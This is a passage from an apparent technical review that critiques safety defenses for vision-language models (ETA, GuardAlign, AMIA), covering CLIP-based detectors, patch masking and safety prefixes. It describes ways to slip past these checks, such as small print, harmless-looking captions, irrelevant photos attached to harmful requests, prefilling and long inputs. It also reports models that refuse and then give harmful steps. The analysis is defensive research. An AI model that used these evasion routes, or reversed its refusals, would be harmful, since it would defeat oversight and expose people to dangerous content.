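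This doesn't prove that CLIP understood the requests, because the check might be reacting to their unusual format. If so, it would also flag a recipe written in the same style. Text in TextVQA's photographs seldom triggers the check, but those photographs look very different from FigStep's images. Testing harmless requests in FigStep's format would settle the question. CLIP can respond to written content in some cases, since Q16, which uses CLIP, found offensive writing in ImageNet.

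Small print is harder for CLIP to read. If a photographed page of 50 lines fills the height of a 336-pixel image, each line gets less than 7 pixels, including spacing. A vision-language model that accepts larger images could follow an instruction on that page even though almost none of the text is legible to the CLIP check.

An attacker might also use printed words to hide unsafe imagery. A large, cheerful caption over a violent photograph would add harmless content to the embedding, as the background does in the worked example. The effect on the score is uncertain, because the caption might also change how the encoder represents the rest of the picture.

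### Categories missing from the sentence

Some misses have causes other than clutter. Cropping the picture to the unsafe object and scoring it again can help show the cause. If the score rises above the threshold, the surroundings probably lowered the original score. If it stays low, the sentence that CLIP compares with the picture may not describe that kind of harm.

A hateful symbol or a poster with false medical claims may match only the general word "unsafe" in ETA's sentence. None of SafeCLIP's categories covers hate symbols, so it may classify a picture of a swastika as neutral even if the symbol fills the frame.

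Adding more categories to one sentence weakens its match with an image that shows only one of them, because the text encoder also compresses everything into a single embedding. Kang and colleagues' argument about mixtures applies to texts as well as images. If a sentence combined seven unrelated categories equally and an image matched only one, the cosine similarity would fall by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$, for example from 0.30 with that category alone to 0.11 with the full sentence. The actual drop should be smaller, since terms such as "violent" and "physically harmful" overlap in meaning.

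The order in which a caption lists objects can matter too. Abbasi and colleagues compared captions listing four objects with captions naming only one. With OpenAI's CLIP, the closest single-object caption named the first object in 50.31% of cases and the fourth in 6.79%. Two text-only encoders favored the last object, so the bias toward the first is not a general property of text encoders.

A second experiment shows how much this can affect a match. CLIP had to choose the correct caption from two for images such as one of a toaster, a car and a hat, with the toaster largest. Its accuracy was 99.59% when the choice was between pairs like "A toaster and a car and a hat" and "A truck and a car and a hat". Accuracy fell to 52.23% when the correct caption named the largest object last and the wrong one named it first, as in "A car and a hat and a toaster" and "A toaster and a car and a truck".

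ETA's sentence lists "unsafe" and "porn" first and "illegal" and "private" last. If the same bias applies to adjectives separated by slashes, the last categories have the least influence on the score. A separate sentence for each category would avoid both problems, although each sentence might need its own threshold.

### Harm that depends on the request

An image may contain nothing unsafe and still be part of a harmful request. Suppose one user uploads a photograph of a woman outside a café and asks what she is drinking. Another uploads the same photograph and asks the model to work out where she lives. ETA's formula uses only the image and the fixed sentence, so both uploads get the same score. The check therefore either flags the harmless question or misses the harmful one.

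This holds for any check that uses only the image, because the information that separates the two cases is in the request. A larger encoder, higher resolution or a longer list of categories can't help, nor can comparing patches separately, as GuardAlign does.

The same limit applies when the text is harmful by itself and the picture is irrelevant, as in VLSafe. A perfect image check would pass all of VLSafe's harmless pictures, and ETA would then return the model's normal answer, even if it was unsafe.

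A user can therefore keep an unsafe answer from triggering ETA's defense by attaching a photograph of a beach, even if the same answer to a text-only request could have triggered it. The photograph may also make the model more likely to comply, as the blank image did on VLSafe.

To catch these cases, a defense has to consider the request, as VLMShield and AdaShield do. Zhu and colleagues add a safety prefix because a request can remain malicious even after GuardAlign has masked the unsafe parts of an image.

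## Does comparing image patches separately find what CLIP misses?

Dividing a photograph into patches should make small unsafe objects easier to find. If a pistol covers 2% of a photograph and lies within one cell of a 4-by-4 grid, it covers 32% of that cell, so the cell's embedding reflects much less of the background. GuardAlign's detector uses this idea and masks the patches that look unsafe instead of flagging the whole image.

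How much comparing patches separately helps depends on where the grid lines fall. A pistol centered on the point where four cells meet covers only 8% of each. Some harm also depends on several patches at once, as when one patch shows a raised knife and another shows the person being threatened.

### GuardAlign's detector step by step

Zhu and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to these steps:

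1. Divide the image into patches and embed each patch with CLIP's image encoder.
2. Embed ten texts for each of eight categories: unsafe, pornographic, violent, political, physical, harmful, illegal and private.
3. Give every patch a weight, so that the weights of all patches add up to 1. Do the same for the ten texts in each category.
4. For each category, use optimal transport to match the patches with the texts at the lowest total cost. Matching a patch with a text costs 1 minus their cosine similarity.
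5. Add up each patch's part of the cost over all eight categories. This is the patch's score, and a low score is supposed to mean a close match with unsafe content.
6. Black out every patch with a score of 0.42 or less, and give the masked image to the vision-language model with the user's request.

A developer can embed the texts once in advance because they never change, but each image has new patches, and encoding each patch separately takes extra time. Several of the same researchers had earlier built COLA, a transport method that helps CLIP classify images despite adversarial noise. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* that COLA, which compares five versions of each image, took 28 minutes to classify a standard test set, while plain CLIP took 10 minutes.

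### Optimal transport with two patches and two texts

Optimal transport measures the distance between two sets of weighted points by the cheapest way of moving one onto the other. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *AWT*, an earlier method for classifying images with CLIP, compare it to moving piles of sand. Here the patches are the piles, the texts are the places where the sand has to go, and the weights are the amounts. If $a_m$ is the weight of patch $m$, $b_n$ the weight of text $n$ and $C_{mn}$ the cost of matching them, the distance is

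$$d = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{m,n} T_{mn} C_{mn}, \qquad \sum_n T_{mn} = a_m, \quad \sum_m T_{mn} = b_n.$$

The transport plan $T$ lists how much weight moves from each patch to each text. The two conditions require that the amounts leaving each patch add up to the patch's weight and that the amounts reaching each text add up to the text's weight.

Suppose an image has a pistol patch with weight 0.6 and a wall patch with weight 0.4, and two texts, "a handgun" and "a threatening scene", each have weight 0.5. The table gives the cost of matching each patch to each text and three possible plans.

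| Match | Cost | Proportional plan | Cheapest plan | Sinkhorn plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pistol, "a handgun" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| pistol, "a threatening scene" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| wall, "a handgun" | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| wall, "a threatening scene" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Total cost | | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The proportional plan splits each patch's weight evenly between the texts, regardless of how well they match. The optimal plan sends as much of the pistol's weight as possible to "a handgun". The wall's weight then has to go to "a threatening scene", although the wall matches neither text, because the conditions require every patch to be matched.

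With many patches and texts, finding the exact lowest-cost plan takes a lot of computation. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) proposed a much faster approximation, which GuardAlign uses. It subtracts $\epsilon$ times the plan's entropy from the cost. Plans that spread weight more evenly have higher entropy, so this favors them, and more strongly when $\epsilon$ is larger.

The calculation starts with the table of values $e^{-C_{mn}/\epsilon}$, which are larger where $C_{mn}$ is smaller. As *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) explains, the Sinkhorn algorithm then rescales the rows and columns in turn until both have the required sums. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, rescaling the rows to 0.6 and 0.4 leaves column sums of 0.69 and 0.31. Rescaling the columns to 0.5 each changes the row sums to 0.58 and 0.42. Further rounds bring both sets of sums close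 to their targets and produce the plan in the last column.

That plan is nearly the proportional one. CLIP's similarities often differ by only a few hundredths, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the value in AWT, smooths away most of the matching. Zhu and colleagues do not give GuardAlign's value, but if it is similar, the detector's results depend much more on the weights than on which patch is matched to which text.

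Tests of AWT suggest the same thing. AWT compares 50 altered versions of an image, such as random crops, with 50 descriptions of each possible class. Zhu, Ji and colleagues report an average accuracy of 67.13% on 14 datasets when AWT averaged the embeddings. Matching the embeddings by optimal transport with equal weights raised this to 67.80%, and adding AWT's weights raised it to 69.59%. On four datasets of unusual images, transport added 0.56 points and the weights added another 3.95 points.

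### The weight formula contradicts its explanation

GuardAlign bases a patch's weight on how clearly the patch belongs to one of the eight categories. CLIP gives the patch a probability $p_i$ for each category $i$, and the entropy of these probabilities is

$$h = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \log p_i.$$

If CLIP puts all the probability on one category, the entropy $h$ is 0. If all eight categories are equally likely, it is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. Zhu and colleagues say that patches with low entropy receive higher weights, but their formula makes the weight proportional to $e^{h}$. A patch for which all eight categories are equally likely therefore gets eight times the weight of a patch for which one category has all the probability.

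The COLA paper gives the same formula with the same contradictory explanation. AWT's formula uses $e^{-h/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so it favors low entropy as intended. Most likely, COLA dropped the minus sign by mistake and GuardAlign copied the error. The experiments may still have used the correct version.

Even with the minus sign, certainty is a questionable measure of danger. Seven of the eight options describe unsafe content, and the eighth, "physical", is hardly a kind of danger. A harmless patch can therefore resemble "private" more than the other seven and count as certain. SafeCLIP has a "neutral" category that such a patch could match instead, but GuardAlign has no equivalent.

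### A harmless patch can score as unsafe

A patch's score is its part of the total cost, so it depends on the patch's weight as well as on how well the patch matches the texts. Since patch $m$ sends out a total weight of $a_m$ in every category, its score is

$$d(m) = a_m \sum_{i=1}^{8} \bar{C}_i(m),$$

where $\bar{C}_i(m)$ is the patch's average cost in category $i$. Halving the weight halves the score, unless the plan also changes. Because a low score means "unsafe", a patch can look unsafe just because its weight is low.

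This happens in the example above, where the optimal plan gives the pistol a score of $0.50 \times 0.70 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.43$ and the wall a score of $0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.36$. With a threshold of 0.42, the detector would mask the wall and leave the pistol visible. Dividing each score by the patch's weight would correct the order, giving 0.72 for the pistol and 0.90 for the wall.

Oddly, the printed formula, which lacks the minus sign, can work better here. If CLIP is more certain about the pistol, the formula gives the pistol the lower weight. With the two weights swapped, the pistol's score becomes 0.28 and the wall's 0.535, so the detector correctly masks the pistol. But the weights still account for most of the difference between the scores. If CLIP were more certain about the wall, the printed formula would restore the original weights and the detector would mask the wall again.

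The fixed threshold also makes the result depend on the number of patches. Suppose every patch has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with every text and all patches have equal weights. The average cost is 0.80 per category, or 6.4 over eight categories, and each patch's score is 6.4 divided by the number of patches. With 9 patches, every score is 0.71 and the method masks nothing, but with 16 patches, every score falls to 0.40 and the whole image turns black.

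These numbers hardly change when a patch matches unsafe text. If one of the 16 patches had a similarity of 0.30 with every text about violence, its score would fall from 0.400 to 0.394, a change of less than 2%. By comparison, the weights can differ by a factor of eight.

The real detector can't be blacking out most images, because Zhu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. So either they used few patches, or their program adjusts the scores in a way the paper omits. Dividing by the weight and averaging over the categories would not be enough, because a score of 0.42 would then require an average similarity of 0.58, far above ETA's threshold of 0.16 for a single sentence.

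AWT and COLA avoid these problems because they don't score patches individually. They calculate one distance between the image and each class, then choose the class with the smallest distance. The weights add up to 1 for every class, so their scale cancels out, and neither method needs a fixed threshold. The success of AWT and COLA in classifying images is therefore weak evidence for GuardAlign's patch scores.

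Released code could show which formula and adjustments the experiments used, but neither Zhu and colleagues' paper nor its ICLR 2026 record links to any. The paper's reproducibility statement refers readers to the written descriptions, which contain the contradictions. The experimental setup section gives the threshold but not the number of patches.

### Most of the texts do not describe unsafe images

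CLIP learned to match images with captions, so a good text for the detector would describe what an unsafe image shows. All 80 of GuardAlign's texts are questions, and many are about content moderation. The illegal category includes "Who monitors and processes reports of illegal content on images?", and the pornographic category includes a question about saving flagged images for later review. Questions like these don't describe unsafe images and might instead match a screenshot of a website's help page.

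A few questions are more suitable, such as "Is there any pornographic content in the image?" But most of the questions about violence don't mention a weapon, injury or attack, and only the word "violent" would match them to a photograph of a stabbing.

The physical category is even stranger, because one of its texts is a question about how lighting conditions reveal "physical contents within an image", which could apply to any image. ETA's sentence contains the phrase "physically harmful", which GuardAlign may have split into two categories, "physical" and "harmful". The other six categories closely match the remaining words in ETA's sentence.

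The questions may also come from an intermediate step of a longer procedure. In AWT, a language model first writes questions about a dataset and then uses them to write visual descriptions of each class, and CLIP receives only the descriptions. GuardAlign's texts resemble the questions from the first step. Zhu, Ji and colleagues found that adding descriptions to the class names raised CLIP's average accuracy from 63.06% to 67.36%, while adding altered images without descriptions raised it only to 63.40%.

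Replacing the questions with plain descriptions, such as "a person pointing a gun", would be an easy experiment. SafeCLIP's accuracy changed by as much as ten points depending on how many descriptions it used, so this change could also have a large effect.

### The proof that transport is never worse than cosine similarity

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that their score never makes more classification errors than ordinary cosine similarity. The proof considers one patch and one category. With a single patch, all the weight goes to the texts in proportion to their own weights, so only one plan is possible and there is nothing to optimize. The proof therefore compares a weighted average of similarities with an unweighted one.

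It measures how well each average separates safe from unsafe patches. Let $\delta_n$ be how much more similar text $n$ is to unsafe patches than to safe ones, on average. If the similarities vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the separation is

$$d' = \frac{\sum_n b_n \delta_n}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_n b_n^2}}.$$

For the proof to hold, this value must be at least as high with GuardAlign's weights as with equal weights. A standard inequality shows that both values have the same upper bound, but this doesn't establish which is higher. The only other argument is that the weights "typically" favor the more informative texts.

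An example shows that the claim is not always true. Suppose two texts are equally informative, with $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = \sigma = 1$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the separation is $1/\sqrt{0.81 + 0.01} \approx 1.10$. With equal weights, it is $1/\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25} \approx 1.41$. Equal weights do better because averaging two equally good measurements cancels more of the noise than relying mostly on one.

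Unequal weights help when one text is much more informative than the other. If the second text had $\delta_2 = 0$, the separation would be 0.99 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.71 with equal weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether GuardAlign's weights improve detection.

The last step of the proof has a separate error. The proof shows that each method's error rate is at most $4/d'^2$, but the conclusion that transport makes fewer errors uses this upper limit for cosine similarity as if it were a lower limit. A method with a lower upper limit can still have a higher error rate. For a separation of 1.41, the limit is 2, which gives no information because no error rate can exceed 1.

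Zhu and colleagues use one sentence to extend the result to several patches and categories. But with several patches, each score is multiplied by the patch's weight, which the proof does not cover.

### How clearly do the scores separate patches?

The main direct evidence for the detector is a plot of scores for safe and unsafe patches. Zhu and colleagues report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 12.49 between the two groups with transport and 1.12 with cosine similarity. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical and has no upper limit.

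If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, transport's divergence of 12.49 would put the averages about 5 standard deviations apart, and cosine similarity's 1.12 would put them about 1.5 apart. A threshold halfway between the averages would then misclassify about 0.6% of patches with transport and 23% with cosine similarity.

The figure of 12.49 is hard to trust, though it would be an impressive improvement. When two samples hardly overlap, their estimated divergence depends heavily on how the calculation treats score ranges where one sample has no patches. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the divergence, how many patches they used or how they decided which ones were unsafe. If the unsafe patches came from different images than the safe ones, the score could also reflect differences in style, as with ETA's threshold.

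The cosine baseline is also weak because it adds up a patch's similarities to all 80 texts, so a strong match with one kind of harm counts for little. A natural alternative would flag a patch when its highest similarity to any text passes a threshold. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether transport is needed or whether most of the benefit comes from looking at patches separately.

Errors also accumulate across patches. If each of an image's 16 patches had an independent 0.6% chance of error, about 9% of harmless images would lose at least one patch.

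### What detection contributes to safer answers

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of patches, the threshold and the CLIP encoder. More patches led to fewer unsafe answers with little change in helpfulness. The method worked with encoders ranging from RN50, an older and smaller model, to SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP. It generally worked better with stronger encoders. These tests measure the vision-language model's final answers, so they don't show whether the detector found the right patches.

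The results for the number of patches are especially ambiguous. Under the published formula, more patches mean lower scores, so a fixed threshold masks more of the image. Unsafe answers could then become rarer just because less of the image reaches the model.

The explanation of the threshold is inconsistent. According to the main text, a moderate value is best, but according to the caption of the same plot, smaller values lead to fewer unsafe answers and higher helpfulness. Under the formula, a smaller threshold masks fewer patches, so it should normally protect less.

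GuardAlign's second component strengthens the model's attention to the safety prefix. Zhu and colleagues tested this component with and without the detector, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL.

| Detector | Stronger attention to the prefix | USR | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 46.04% | 7.64 |
| no | yes | 32.12% | 8.05 |
| yes | yes | 10.31% | 8.63 |

Adding the detector lowered the USR by about 22 points, more than the prefix did. But the table has no row for the detector alone, so it's unclear whether masking works well by itself or mainly helps the prefix by removing image content that competes with it.

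Zhu and colleagues tested detection alone on two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4V, whose attention outsiders can't adjust. On SPA-VL, the safety scores, apparently on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 7.36 to 7.41 for Gemini and from 7.02 to 7.23 for GPT-4V. On MM-SafetyBench, they rose from 7.15 to 7.28 for Gemini and from 6.97 to 7.06 for GPT-4V. Zhu and colleagues call these gains consistent, but the largest is about a fifth of a point, and they give no estimate of random variation. These models were probably safer than LLaVA to begin with, but scores near 7 leave considerable room for improvement.

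### AMIA and the effect of masking at random

A drop in unsafe answers after masking doesn't prove that the mask covered the unsafe part of the image. *AMIA* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a test of another masking defense.

AMIA divides the image into 16 patches, measures how similar each one is to the user's text, and blacks out the 3 least similar, without checking for unsafe content. This is meant to break up adversarial noise while keeping the parts of the image that the question is about. AMIA also adds an instruction for the model to state the essential intention of the request before answering it, with attention to safety, ethics and law.

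Zhang, Miao and colleagues compared this with blacking out patches at random. They tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on 800 attacks that combined 200 harmful requests with four adversarial images and a suffix asking for an enthusiastic yes. They measured usefulness on MMVP, which has 300 harmless questions about pictures.

| Intention instruction | Masked patches | Attacks without a harmful answer | Accuracy on MMVP |
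|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| no | random | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| no | least relevant | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| yes | none | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| yes | random | 88.9% | 58.7% |
| yes | least relevant | 89.5% | 63.0% |

Random masking protected the model almost as well as AMIA's choice of patches. This makes sense for adversarial noise, which covers the whole image and can fail when any part is missing. The choice of patches mattered mainly for harmless questions. Without the instruction, the model answered about 15 fewer of 300 questions correctly with random masking and about 5 fewer with AMIA's masking.

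The position of the mask should matter much more for a visible weapon or a printed phrase, but GuardAlign still needs the same comparison. If blacking out an equal number of random patches lowered the USR nearly as much, the detector's ability to locate danger would explain little of the drop.

Masking was also less effective than AMIA's instruction. Masking alone raised the defense success rate by about 20 points, while the instruction alone raised it by 38. Masking may contribute even less against attacks that print a harmful phrase in the image, because the user's text refers to that phrase and AMIA tries to preserve patches relevant to the text. In one example, the printed phrase is about tracking someone's location without permission, and the undefended model lists the steps. With AMIA, the model first identifies the intention and then refuses.

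GuardAlign, by contrast, should black out the phrase in the same image. The model would then have no information about which activity the user meant, so it could hardly give harmful steps. But it also couldn't identify the request as harmful or explain a refusal. And if the mask covered only part of the phrase, the model might be able to guess the rest from the remaining words.

### When a harmless question needs the masked region

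A mask removes information that an honest user may need. Suppose someone photographs several kitchen knives and asks which one is best for bread. If GuardAlign masks the knives, the model can only guess or reply that they aren't visible. A parent might photograph a bottle of drain cleaner and ask what to do after a child has swallowed some. Masking the label could hide the name of the chemical and make the answer less safe. GuardAlign could also black out parts of an election leaflet under its political category when a user asks for a summary.

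A safety prefix may make the model's answers to such questions more cautious, but the model can still answer them. Masking a label removes information that no prefix can restore. AMIA's instruction at least includes a note that some regions are black because of masking, which may discourage the model from treating them as part of the scene. GuardAlign's prefix does not mention the mask.

Zhang, Miao and colleagues tested AMIA on three sets of harmless questions and found that it lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average across three models. For both LLaVA models, accuracy fell more on AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, dropping by 3.3 points. The drop may be larger on diagrams because an answer can depend on labels and arrows in several places. These figures measure the combined effect of the mask and the intention instruction.

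In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy on MMVP stayed about the same when AMIA masked one to three patches and fell when it masked four. Three patches are 19% of the image, and AMIA masks them in every image, including harmless ones. GuardAlign can leave a harmless image intact if no patch falls below the threshold.

GuardAlign's accuracy on general benchmarks rose slightly, which suggests that it rarely masks anything important in ordinary pictures. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to removing misleading image content. However, these benchmarks probably contain few questions about knives, chemicals or political posters. Zhu and colleagues report no test in which a harmless question depends on a region that the detector masks.

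ETA avoids this problem because it never alters the image. A masking defense could use ETA's answer check and mask patches only if the model's answer from the full image looks unsafe. The parent would then get advice based on the label, but flagged requests would take longer because the model would have to answer again.

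## Why does a safety prefix weaken in long responses, and can this be prevented?

A safety prefix appears only once, but every sentence after it also has to be safe. In a late reversal, the answer opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful content, often after a word such as "However".

### Refusals that last one sentence

Ding and colleagues saw models refuse at first and then comply when they used ETA's response prefill without the sentence search. In one example, a user asks LLaVA-1.5-7B for illicit ways to exploit loopholes in the driver's license system. The model completes the opening sentence by declining to encourage illegal activities. The next sentence begins with "However" and leads to a list that includes forging licenses and bribing officials. In the car-alarm example, the model also refuses for one sentence, then gives almost the same advice as it does without a defense.

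Ding and colleagues report this pattern for "a significant portion" of the samples they first classified as unsafe, but give no count. With the prefill alone, 82 of 265 answers on SPA-VL were unsafe, and some of those may have been harmful from the first sentence. Zhu and colleagues give only one example of late reversal, from the same dataset. We therefore don't know how often it happens, although it would be easy to count the unsafe answers that begin with a refusal.

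Ding and colleagues call the prefill "shallow alignment" because it gives the answer a safe style without controlling the content that follows. Zhu and colleagues instead argue that the model pays less attention to the prefix as it combines the image with the text. If Zhu and colleagues are right, strengthening or repeating the prefix could help. But if the model never learned to keep refusing, more attention to the prefix may achieve little.

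### Safety training that mainly shapes the first tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Ding and colleagues cite this paper to support the finding that a prefix alone is not enough.

A safety prefix may weaken in long responses because safety training mainly affects how a response begins. For a harmful request, training has to make "I cannot" more likely than "Sure". Once an answer begins with "I cannot", even a model without safety training will probably continue with something like a refusal, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. The model therefore learns to start a refusal but gets little training in maintaining it. Meanwhile, the harmful request is still in the input, and a list of methods is still a natural response to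 it.

If this is right, reversals would be more common in long answers even if the prefix kept all its influence, because every new sentence is another chance for one. If each sentence after the refusal had a 3% chance of turning harmful, the chance of a reversal within $n$ sentences would be $1 - 0.97^n$, or 14% for 5 sentences and 46% for 20. Evidence that a prefix weakens would therefore have to show that the chance of a reversal per sentence rises as the answer goes on, not just that longer answers contain more harm.

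Some evidence suggests that the start of an answer reveals much about the rest. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a finished answer would be harmful, using only the model's internal state after the first generated token. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across two text-only models and five sets of prompts.

They also tested whether this early state influences the answer. Shifting it away from the direction associated with harm lowered the share of harmful answers from 79.31% to 70.00%. A random shift lowered it to 74.41%, so about half of the drop could come from shifting the state in any direction. The first token seems to matter, but most answers were still harmful after the shift.

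### How other tokens crowd out the prefix

Attention dilution is the fall in the prefix's share of attention as other tokens compete for it. Suppose a prefix has $m$ tokens, each with $r$ times the attention weight of an ordinary token, and there are $n$ ordinary tokens. Since attention weights sum to one, the prefix's share is

$$\frac{rm}{rm + n}.$$

Suppose a safety prefix has 20 tokens, each with five times the attention weight of an ordinary token. An image and a short request in LLaVA-1.5 add roughly 600 other tokens, so the prefix receives $100/700$, or 14%, of the attention. After the model has written 1,000 tokens of its answer, there are 1,600 other tokens and the prefix's share falls to $100/1{,}700$, or 6%.

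| Length of the answer so far | Other tokens | Share of attention on the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 600 | 14.3% |
| 15 tokens (about one sentence) | 615 | 14.0% |
| 250 tokens | 850 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,600 | 5.9% |
| 3,000 tokens | 3,600 | 2.7% |

Dilution of this kind can't explain the examples in *ETA*. In both, the reversal starts with "However", the twelfth word of the answer. One sentence barely changes the prefix's share of attention, so something else must have caused the reversal. Shallow safety training explains these cases better, though dilution could still matter for reversals several paragraphs into an answer.

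The effect of new tokens on safety depends on their content as well as their number. If an answer keeps refusing, each new sentence takes some attention from the prefix but also reinforces the refusal. If the answer switches to complying, each harmful sentence makes another more likely. An answer can therefore stay safe as the prefix loses attention, or turn harmful while the prefix still receives plenty.

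### Layer depth is not answer length

The main evidence for dilution in *GuardAlign* is Zhu and colleagues' plot of the attention that LLaVA gives to the prefix at each layer. This attention falls from the early layers to the late ones. However, every token passes through all the layers before the model chooses the next one. The same curve could apply to the first word of an answer and to the five-hundredth, so it doesn't show whether the prefix weakens as the answer grows.

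Attention to the prefix may normally decline across layers, because once the early layers have added the prefix's content to a token's internal representation, attending to it again in later layers is less useful. Plotting attention to the prefix against position in the answer would test dilution more directly.

In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) measured attention for each generated token in nine text-only models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, they kept the question and relevant evidence the same, varied the amount of neutral filler, and tracked how much attention the last layer gave to the beginning of the prompt. This attention was close to zero throughout at a context length of 1,446, but stayed much higher at a length of 192.

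This supports the idea that additional text takes attention from an instruction. But the filler was in the input before the answer began, and the experiment covered only 60 generated tokens, or a few sentences, so it shows the effect of a long input more clearly than that of a long answer. An image could have a similar effect in a vision-language model, since LLaVA-1.5 adds 576 image tokens to the input. Much of the dilution may therefore happen before the answer starts.

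Distance from the prefix could weaken its effect further. Marwah and colleagues explain that common methods of encoding word order give more weight to recent tokens, so text at the beginning can lose attention because it is far away, as well as because more tokens compete with it. They also cite Li and colleagues (2024) for the finding that attention to the initial prompt decays as the context grows, even when the instruction is still relevant.

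The same process could cause instructions to lose their effect over a dialogue, because an instruction at the start competes with every later turn. A defense can reduce this problem by adding a new prefix to each request, but this doesn't help within a single long answer.

Marwah and colleagues developed a "fatigue index" that combines attention to the prompt with changes in the model's internal state and in its certainty about the next token. The index predicts when a model's performance will degrade, but this doesn't show that the loss of attention causes the decline. The study also did not include safety prefixes.

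### What long inputs do to safety classifiers

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) provide stronger evidence that dilution can harm safety decisions. They tested 15 classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, placing an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varying the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. As the text grew longer, the share of unsafe texts detected fell by about 50 percentage points on average. In six classifiers they examined more closely, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1.

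To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead of harmless text. This kept the input just as long without diluting the passage.

| Added text | Detection at 256 words | Detection at 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless text | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 points |
| copies of the unsafe passage | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 points |

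Most of the loss therefore came from competition with harmless text. The remaining drop of about 18 points suggests that length causes some problems by itself.

These results don't transfer directly to safety prefixes, because a classifier has to find an unsafe passage, while a vision-language model has to follow an instruction. Attention to the unsafe passage fell by at most a factor of 5.1 while the input became 128 times longer, so the classifiers seem to have partly compensated for the extra text. The calculation with 20 prefix tokens assumes no such compensation and may exaggerate the loss. But these classifiers were trained to detect unsafe text, and LLaVA has no comparable training to keep attending to a prefix.

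In *ForeSight*, Wang and colleagues tracked a safety signal through the answer by applying their first-token classifier, without retraining, to the model's state at later tokens. The classifier remained useful in both models. Its accuracy was fairly stable on Llama-3.1-8B but declined at later positions on Qwen3-8B.

The decline could mean that Qwen3-8B loses information about harm, or that it represents the same information differently later in the response, in a form the original classifier can't detect. Training a new classifier for each position would help distinguish these explanations. The difference between the models suggests that a longer answer doesn't always weaken the safety signal to the same extent.

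### Long reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write thousands of intermediate tokens before their final answer. In the worked example, a prefix placed before 3,000 tokens of reasoning receives only 2.7% of the attention when the final answer begins. A prefix placed after the reasoning would be closer to the answer, but the model may have worked out the harmful content by then.

Zhu and colleagues say they have not explored reasoning models, so their results don't show whether GuardAlign's prefix would stay effective through a long chain of reasoning.

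Long outputs also make harmful passages harder to detect. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, classifiers caught 83.5% of unsafe responses when the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, but only 33.6% when it made up less than 0.5%. ETA's answer check may have a similar weakness because it gives the whole answer a single score. A short harmful passage in a long, otherwise acceptable answer might not lower the score enough to trigger the defense.

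### Models that become cautious at the end

In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues describe "delayed safety awareness", the opposite of late reversal. A model under attack first gives harmful instructions and then warns against using them. In one example, it explains how to break into someone's computer and then adds that doing so without consent is illegal and unethical.

Tang and colleagues recorded where words that signal caution appeared in answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Most appeared at the beginning or end. In a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes a compliant opening for the answer, the cautious words moved toward the end. This is partly because the attacker's opening leaves no room for a refusal at the beginning.

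The return of caution at the end of a response is hard to explain by dilution alone. If a model's safety only faded as the text grew, it should be weakest at the end. The danger may become easier for the model to recognize as harmful text accumulates. Alternatively, the model may have learned to end with a warning because texts about dangerous activities often do, which wouldn't require it to have become more willing to refuse. Either way, the warning doesn't undo the harm, because the user already has the instructions.

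Tang and colleagues also compared the models' internal states on 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that had similar text but different images. The states for the two kinds of prompt were easy to separate at the start of the answer and harder in the middle. This fits the idea that safety training works best at the opening. But the experiment didn't use a safety prefix, so it shows how the model's own caution changes, not how a prefix loses its effect.

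### GuardAlign's attention calibration

GuardAlign tries to keep the prefix effective by increasing the attention it receives. Its full prefix, about 25 words long, tells the model to answer in a harmless, ethical, legal and responsible way. Unlike ETA's prefill, it only recommends that the answer begin with "As an AI assistant".

The prefix is an instruction to answer "the above QUESTION", which implies that it comes after the question. But the calibration can work only if the prefix comes first, so either the wording or the described order must be wrong. The prefix might still work with the wrong wording if it is in the right place, but the contradiction makes the method harder to reproduce.

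The calibration changes the raw attention scores before softmax turns them into weights. Let $z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ be the score of request token $i$ for prefix token $j$. In the middle layers, where Zhu and colleagues say the model combines image and text most strongly, GuardAlign replaces this score with

$$\hat{z}_{ij} = z_{ij} + \gamma\, m_{ij}\, z_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = \max(0,\; q_i \cdot k_j).$$

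All other scores stay the same. The best-performing value of $\gamma$, the strength of the calibration, was 1.20.

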